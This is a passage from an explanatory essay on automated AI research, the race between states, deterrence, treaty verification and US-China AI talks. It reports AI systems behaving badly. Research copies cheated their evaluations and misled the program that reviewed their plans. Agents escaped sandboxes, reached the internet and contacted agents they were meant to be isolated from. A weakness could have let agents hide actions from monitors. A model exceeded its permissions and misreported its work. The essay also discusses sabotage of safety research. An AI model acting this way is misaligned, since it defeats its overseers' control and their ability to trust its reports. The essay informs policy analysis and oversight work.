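Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people with experience of AI safety research to propose methods for seven of the ten problems, giving them up to eight hours each. The copies overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. But the people couldn't test and improve their ideas, while the copies' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck probably raised it. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison. Still, the copies cost far less, at about $4 an hour to run compared with the $150 an hour the researchers received.

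Another experiment was closer to what a developer would need during rapid progress, when each generation of AI might have to help make a stronger one safe. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours, Sonnet 5's best attempt scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten problems, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. However, the early version had already received some alignment training, and the audit covered only the ten problems.

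Anthropic has also automated part of the search for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. In February 2026 it set a goal of building a system that could find as many jailbreaks as the hundreds of people in its bug bounty programme. By Anthropic's own assessment in *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it met this goal in October, nearly three months early.

### When there is no test to pass

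In all these cases, the researchers already knew what problem they were looking for and had a way to measure it. Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to research that is more open-ended and harder to check. More capable models may misbehave in ways nobody has thought to test for, and then the copies would have no score to improve.

Testing could also take much longer. The copies could try about 150 methods because each took half an hour of training. If a dangerous behaviour appeared only after an AI agent had worked alone for several days, each attempt to correct it might take days to test. Chen and colleagues worry that safety could then improve more slowly than capability, because feedback on capability is easier to get. A developer in a hurry might correct the familiar problems and move on before anyone had found the others.

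Chen and colleagues also caught the copies cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of these copies retested the same model in the hope of a luckier score, but a few tried to mislead the program that reviewed their plans. None of the reported methods came from cheating. But if two million copies each made one attempt a day and cheated at the same rate, there would be 48,000 cases a day, far too many for people to investigate. Opus 4.8 also did the final check for cheating, so it might have had the same blind spots as the copies.

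These copies weren't trying very hard to avoid being caught. A misaligned system might produce convincing safety research with a deliberate mistake in it, which a rushed human reviewer could easily miss. Chan and colleagues warn that such a system could "poison" its successors by interfering with their development. As people did less of the research themselves, they would also lose the expertise to notice such sabotage, and recent AI systems have already become harder to oversee.

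### Harms that speed up more than defences

Even good safety research helps only once people use it, and a vaccine can lag behind a virus for the same reason. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a vaccine takes two months to design and ten months to test, manufacture and distribute. If AI made design ten times faster, the vaccine would be ready in about ten months instead of twelve. If an attacker needed twelve months to design a dangerous virus, the same speed-up would cut that to about five weeks.

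The example exaggerates the attacker's advantage, because making a virus also takes laboratory work that copies on a computer couldn't speed up as much. But haste could make the imbalance worse. Chan and colleagues point out that AI systems able to help with dangerous biology might arrive before adequate safeguards against misuse. A developer could reduce this risk by using its early copies to improve those safeguards, but it would have to do so before making the next model more capable.

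Attackers and defenders should be more evenly matched in cyber security, because copies could find a flaw in a program, then write and test a fix without waiting for a factory to make anything. Both sides could work at machine speed, though Chan and colleagues note that human organisations could slow the defenders down.

This happened in 2026 with Brotli, a data compression tool that many websites rely on. OpenAI's agents found a flaw in it that attackers could use to run their own programs on other people's computers. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying error in February, before anyone knew it was a security risk, but had not released a new version. Most of the people who needed the correction went without it for months. Even after a release, attackers can still exploit the flaw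 at any affected organisation that hasn't installed the new version.

### What developers did under pressure in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it didn't have adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic was therefore least likely to pause when competition was closest.

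OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August, after the attack on Hugging Face, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September, one of its research models used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and had teams of AI agents try to escape its restricted research environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that some of the agents reached the live internet and found ways to communicate with agents they were supposed to be isolated from.

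OpenAI fixed the flaws, blocked internet access and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after it had stopped. It decided for itself when it was safe to resume. Three weeks later, METR and Redwood Research reported other weaknesses they had found during a review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI said it had corrected every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this.

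OpenAI also cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its permissions and for how it reported its work to users, according to The Citizen's *OpenAI halts GPT‑6.1 Astra launch over safety flaws*. OpenAI had designed the model to work more independently and keep going when it met an obstacle, and in tests it sometimes took this too far, Origo's *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (2026) reports.

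Cancelling GPT-6.1 delayed OpenAI's next flagship model by only a few weeks. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) dates the release of GPT-6.2 Astra to 17 November, seven weeks after OpenAI announced the cancellation. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) describes it as the first model OpenAI has released to the public with a "high" rating for its ability to speed up AI development. OpenAI responded to the models' greater capabilities with more monitoring and stricter filters.

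Anthropic went further at the end of November. It paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed early training of its next one by six weeks, until January, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei said the training delay was a precaution, not a response to a particular incident. The company had already moved dozens of employees to safety work and planned to move more than 100 others. Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA* adds that Amodei would extend the delay if he wasn't satisfied with their progress by January.

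Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones. This delay is small at today's pace but would matter much more if progress accelerated. In the example where progress becomes ten times faster in 17 months, the ninth doubling of software quality takes about two weeks, so a 14-day wait would roughly double the time it takes. A company that followed the rule could go through at most 26 generations of newly trained models a year, however fast its copies worked. The copies could still improve the tools around an existing model during the wait, and competitors would not have to wait.

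Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose on news of the delay, less than two weeks after the company's stock market debut. She also describes growing criticism of Anthropic from people in AI safety who were once its closest allies. One critic, thezvi, argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's race towards superintelligence encourages other companies to race too, even if Anthropic also encourages them to adopt better safety practices.

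These decisions make it harder to argue that competition always prevents companies from stopping. But the companies that paused lost only days or weeks of progress at today's pace. No company has yet had to decide whether to pause for six weeks when that would mean losing a year's worth of progress.

### Preparing in advance

Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare their responses now and activate them when evidence of rapid progress appears, because ordinary lawmaking would be too slow. For example, a legislature could spend a year debating limits on automated AI research that would take effect once progress passed an agreed speed. It would still have to decide how to measure that speed, and a limit written for one kind of AI system might not suit the next.

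Governments would also need to know what was happening inside the companies, which can use new models in their own research long before the public sees them. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report how much of their research AI does, how quickly their software is improving, and how they divide their spending among human researchers, experiments and running copies. Governments could also require companies to report incidents involving unreleased models. Outside experts could test new models before a company used them internally, or work inside the company, as government inspectors do at American nuclear power plants.

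Amodei now supports some similar rules. In November he called for risk assessments that include models companies use only internally, mandatory testing by government agencies or other outsiders, and measures to prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement. Anthropic plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

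Chan and colleagues also want governments to consider limiting how quickly AI systems can become more capable. A company might have to show that it could monitor its automated researchers before running more of them, or it might have to keep them on computers with no connection to the outside world. Data centre operators could prepare to shut down particular research projects in an emergency without switching off everything else. Governments could influence what the copies worked on by offering tax incentives, computing power or prizes for safety research and for treatments that companies would otherwise neglect.

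Governments could abuse these powers. A government could use badly designed rules to slow every company except one it favoured, and even fair rules could delay useful discoveries. Chan and colleagues therefore also want governments to strengthen the checks on their own use of AI. Governments could publish information about how their systems should behave and require those systems to follow the law. Citizens' groups could have timely access to AI that can help them detect and challenge unlawful decisions. Governments could also use AI to speed up their own work and write emergency plans for mass unemployment or a loss of control. Some of these safeguards would take years to set up, so a government that waited for the copies to appear would probably be too late.

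## How rivalry between states would shape their use

A company that pauses alone may lose customers, but a government that holds back its own AI companies also has to worry that a hostile state will get the copies first and use them against it. That worry could shift copies from medicine or safety research to hacking, weapons and even faster AI development, even if nobody knows how much a lead would be worth.

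### How a small lead could grow

Suppose two countries are improving their AI at the same pace, and one is four months behind. The leader then automates its AI research and progresses ten times faster. The follower will automate its own research four months later, but until then it continues at the old pace. The table measures progress in months at the old pace.

| Months since the leader sped up | Leader's progress since then | Follower's progress since then | Gap |
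|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 13 |
| 2 | 20 | 2 | 22 |
| 3 | 30 | 3 | 31 |
| 4 | 40 | 4 | 40 |

After four months the follower speeds up too, and the gap stays at 40 months of progress at the old pace, even though the follower was never more than four months behind by the calendar.

The gap would keep growing if the leader's progress kept accelerating. In the earlier example, where progress becomes ten times faster in 17 months, a country four months behind would start with software about half as efficient as the leader's. By the end, the leader's software would be more than 20 times as efficient, so the leader could run more than 20 times as many copies on the same number of chips.

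Chan and colleagues warn that a state could turn a modest lead in military research or operations into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace, where copies could act at machine speed. Other advantages would take longer to use. Copies might design a missile defence in weeks, but people would still have to build and test it, and the rival's nuclear submarines would remain at sea in the meantime. Chan and colleagues also note that progress could make relations between states more stable in fields where defence has the advantage.

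The lead might not last, either. If the leader's progress hit a limit, the follower could reach the same limit four months later. A government that expected this might feel pressure to use its advantage while it had one.

### What would shrink the gap

Theft could erase a country's lead in a day, because a rival that stole the model's file and had enough chips could run the same copies as the developer. If AI progress were ten times as fast as it is today, the stolen model would be out of date after one month by what now amounts to ten months of progress. But by then the thief would have had a month of work from automated researchers, which it previously lacked.

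Published methods help a follower more slowly because it still has to train a model, but knowing which idea worked lets it skip the experiments that failed. Human researchers also take ideas with them when they change employers, so a company that relied on copies instead might leak less.

A follower can also train its model on a better model's answers, a method called distillation. This works only if the follower can query the better model, so companies that kept their best models for their own research would prevent it.

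Open models, which anyone can download and run, narrow the gap for every country, and many of the strongest come from China. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. The four-month gap in the example is at the short end of that range. These figures cover only released models. If the leader stopped releasing its best models, the measured lag could stay at a few months while the real one grew to several years' worth of progress.

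Chips are much harder to copy than software. A country with a fifth as many chips as the leader could run only a fifth as many copies of a stolen model, and it would also have fewer chips for experiments.

### Whether a democracy should get there first

In his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known case that the United States and its allies had to build superintelligence before China did. In the 1991 Gulf War, a coalition with weapons a couple of decades more advanced defeated a large Iraqi army and lost few of its own soldiers. Aschenbrenner thought an intelligence explosion could produce that kind of superiority from a much shorter head start.

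He also wanted a long lead for the sake of safety, because a country two months ahead would have to rush, while one two years ahead could spend some of that time making its systems safe. He therefore called for far stricter security at AI companies to stop China from stealing their models and methods. Once the democracies were ahead, they could use their AI systems to build defences and offer other countries a share of the civilian benefits.

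Amodei proposed something similar the same year in *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would secure its chip supply, keep advanced chips from its adversaries and use AI to gain military superiority, then share the benefits with countries that joined it. In January 2026 he added that democracies should use AI for defence but not for mass surveillance or propaganda against their own citizens, because obedient copies could also help a small group seize power at home.

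At that time Amodei thought stopping or substantially slowing AI development was unrealistic, since authoritarian countries would continue. He preferred to deny them chips for a few years and use the extra time to develop AI more carefully. By September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he also wanted outside evaluators in the AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries.

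A country's lead in AI makes AI safer only if its government is willing to give some of that lead up. A government that had spent years trying to stay ahead would have to let its rival narrow the gap while its own companies ran safety tests. It would also have to know how far ahead it was, which would be difficult if the rival kept its best models secret. A rival that expected to be dominated would have more reason to steal the leader's models, cut its own safety work or attack.

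### Sabotage as a deterrent

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that if any state tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, and that because each state would expect this, none would try. The paper calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. It was written by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive; and Alexandr Wang, a technology executive.

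A rival state would have reason to act whether or not it expected the developers to keep control of a superintelligent system, because their government could use a controlled system to dominate everyone else, and an uncontrolled one could endanger everyone. The rival could begin by spying on the project and secretly interfering with training. If that failed, it could launch cyberattacks on the data centre's power or cooling, and eventually fire missiles at the building.

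Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang deny that they are advocating attacks. They compare themselves to Cold War writers who analysed mutual assured destruction without wanting a nuclear war, and they contrast their approach with calls to win a monopoly on superintelligence. They argue that states can already sabotage AI projects, so the task is to make the resulting standoff stable. Chan and colleagues also expect that the prospect of a decisive lead could prompt rivals to take or threaten preemptive action.

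Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) differs from nuclear deterrence in timing. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an unmistakable attack, whereas under MAIM a state would have to attack first, based on what it believed its rival was about to build.

Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) warns that deterrence would fail if a state missed the signs of a dangerous project, and could start a conflict if the state saw signs of one that didn't exist. Automated AI research would be especially easy to miss, because a developer could begin it by moving copies from customer service to research on chips it already had, without changing how the data centre looked in satellite photographs.

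In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objected to drawing the line at the point where AI systems were rapidly improving themselves. He wanted it drawn earlier because rivals might otherwise have too little time to respond. A tenfold speed-up would support his point, because the project would make another 20 months' worth of progress while rivals spent two months gathering evidence and agreeing on a response.

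Sabotage might also fail. In *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), Peter Wildeford, a forecaster who writes about AI policy, doubted that states could count on stopping a rival's project. Destroying a data centre would reduce the number of copies, but the model could survive as a backup elsewhere. The attacker might have to strike repeatedly, against a country that might have nuclear weapons.

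In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered critics of the scheme by arguing that deterrence can work without perfect information or a perfectly clear line, as it has before, and that the alternatives are worse. Their reply addresses the demand for certainty better than it addresses the shortage of time for negotiation. Cold War governments could negotiate over missiles that took years to build, but with AI a rival's strategic position could change during a single round of talks.

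### An agreed slowdown and how to check it

Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, has become openly worried about control. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that he published an essay on 22 November 2026 saying it was hard to imagine people staying in control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are, and urging AI researchers to leave the "default path". Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, responded by calling on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

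A ban in one country would not bind the others, so some people want the leading states to slow down together. The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* and the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* both favour an agreed slowdown. In 2025, Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed a detailed treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would limit how much computation anyone could use to train a model, track AI chips, and ban research that moved AI closer to superintelligence.

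The treaty would have to cover research because better software would erode the limit on training. If training efficiency doubled every 4.5 months, after two and a half years a developer within the limit could train a model that would once have needed 100 times as much computation.

If both countries in the earlier example kept to today's pace, the follower would remain four months behind. But if one of them secretly progressed ten times faster, it would gain nine months on the other every month, so inspectors would have to detect the speedup within weeks.

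Inspectors would be looking for activity that is easy to hide. A copy designing a better training method runs on the same chips as a copy helping a customer, and it may be the same model. Cheating would not require many chips, either. By Chan and colleagues' central estimate, 1% of OpenAI's inference compute could support 200,000 researcher-equivalents, about 20 times the staff of all the frontier developers. Inspectors who could account for 99% of the company's computing might still miss that workforce, although its experiments would need more chips.

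*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, examines how inspections might work and sets out six layers of checks for AI projects that use thousands of advanced chips. The first layer relies on security features inside the chips, the next two use separate monitoring devices, and the last three depend on people.

A chip could produce a signed record of the program it had run. Network taps could record the data moving between chips, which would help reveal a large training run because its chips have to exchange data constantly. Sensors could measure electricity use to show whether the chips had done more work than their owner declared. Inspectors could choose random pieces of the declared work and rerun them on computers they trusted. A mismatch could mean that the owner had given them the wrong program or data, but small numerical differences can also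 make an honest rerun come out differently. Baker and colleagues therefore consider how to make a model's output exactly repeatable.

Random checks can be powerful. Suppose a company runs 500 pieces of forbidden research and gives inspectors a false description of each, and the inspectors rerun 1% of all its work. The chance that they miss all 500 is

0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.7%

A rerun wouldn't expose every lie, however. It could show that a copy had received a particular request and written a particular program, but not whether the request came from a customer or from the company's own researchers. Somebody would have to examine the content of the work, and companies would be reluctant to show their secrets to a foreign government. Inspectors at known data centres would also miss chips a state had hidden elsewhere.

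Whistleblowers could help with both problems. But if copies did the work, far fewer people would know about a secret research programme, so whistleblowing would become a weaker check just as the research sped up. Baker and colleagues thought states could eventually verify compliance with rules on large-scale AI, but some of the necessary technology did not yet exist or had not been tested against a serious attempt to defeat it.

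### What war games have found

No government has yet had to choose between slowing down and letting a rival pull ahead, so researchers have had people act out the choice. In the game Intelligence Rising, teams that have included people from government, industry and universities play governments and AI companies, and decide what to develop and whether to cooperate. Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues described what facilitators saw in 43 games over four years in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024).

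Races between the teams repeatedly made the simulated world less stable. Players often reached international agreements but had trouble keeping them. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal, and an unexpected crisis could change the course of a game.

The AI Futures Project ran about 25 tabletop exercises while preparing *AI 2027*. Players took roles such as the US president, the head of an AI company, the Chinese government or the AI systems themselves. In the published story, China steals an American company's model and stays only months behind. The company then has to decide whether to slow down after finding signs that its newest system is misaligned. The story has a separate ending for each choice.

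In the *Infinite Potential* exercises, which the American research organisation RAND described in 2025, players acted as senior US officials during a large cyberattack whose source was unclear. The response they favoured depended heavily on whether they blamed a foreign state or uncontrolled AI agents.

Exercises like these can reveal decisions that nobody has prepared for, but they can't show how likely any outcome is. The designers choose how fast AI improves and how well sabotage works. If their rules let automated research run ten times faster, players will find that a small lead matters. The players also often have a particular interest in AI, and unlike real leaders, they don't risk losing an election or a city if they choose badly.

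### What Washington and Beijing have done

President Donald Trump declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, according to VOA, though he also said at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November 2026 that "we have to be careful". TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argues American companies must keep their lead to counter dangerous Chinese uses of AI.

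The United States tries to protect that lead by restricting China's access to chips. Chinese companies can buy Nvidia's H200 under licence but not its most advanced processors. The Commerce Department recently extended the restrictions to Chinese organisations that rent computing power from data centres abroad. Bessent said China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to develop its own chips, and he thought it was probably many years behind. If he is right, the controls could sharply limit how many copies China can run. They would do less to prevent it from acquiring better software, and they give it a strong reason to stop depending on American chips.

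China can retaliate by withholding materials. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures after the latest restrictions. China's suspension of its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was also due to end in late November.

The two governments have nevertheless begun to talk about AI. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that they held their first dialogue in September 2026, during trade talks in the United States. At a summit in Washington soon afterwards, Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official announcements, which differ slightly. The White House promised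 another exchange "by November" and called the subject "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, while China promised one "in November" and kept the term AI.

The US-China channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked what would happen if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, as OpenAI's agents had broken into other organisations' systems. It was unclear how either government could assure the other that it hadn't ordered an attack. Players in RAND's game faced a similar uncertainty.

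Before the US and China could notify each other of an AI incident, each government would have to find out about it. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said each country would need to make its major AI companies report serious incidents. The governments would then have to agree on when to notify each other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected them to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. That threshold would exclude early signs of trouble that had not yet caused harm, such as copies hiding their work from a developer.

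*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by 玉渊谭天, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, raised similar questions. It proposed that the November exchange define a "major risk" and a serious loss of control, and that the two sides settle how quickly they must report an incident, what information they must share and what would happen if one failed to report.

Bessent set out the American aims on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two countries to keep competing, but also to share good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in charge.

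When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough. Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to ensure AI "remains under human control", according to the Chinese news agency Xinhua, which Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites. Bessent later said the leaders had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own.

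This understanding did not appear in any written statement after the talks, and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. A person might still approve every decision but have too little time to question any of them.

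The Shenzhen summit was separate from the exchange that the two governments had promised for November. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, gave the date of that exchange as 27 November. Gilad Abiri's commentary in Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), was published on 24 November with a caption that still described the exchange as due that month. Both articles came out before the planned date, so they confirm that the governments intended to meet but not that they did.

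A slowdown seems a long way off. Kyle Chan called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the modest results of the September summit might already be close to the most that current relations allowed. He said China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up.

Abiri wants the governments' next discussions to cover what developers must do before they release a system. Such requirements could make public models safer in both countries. But rules that apply only at release would not cover copies doing research inside a company, so they would come too late to control how a lead begins to grow.
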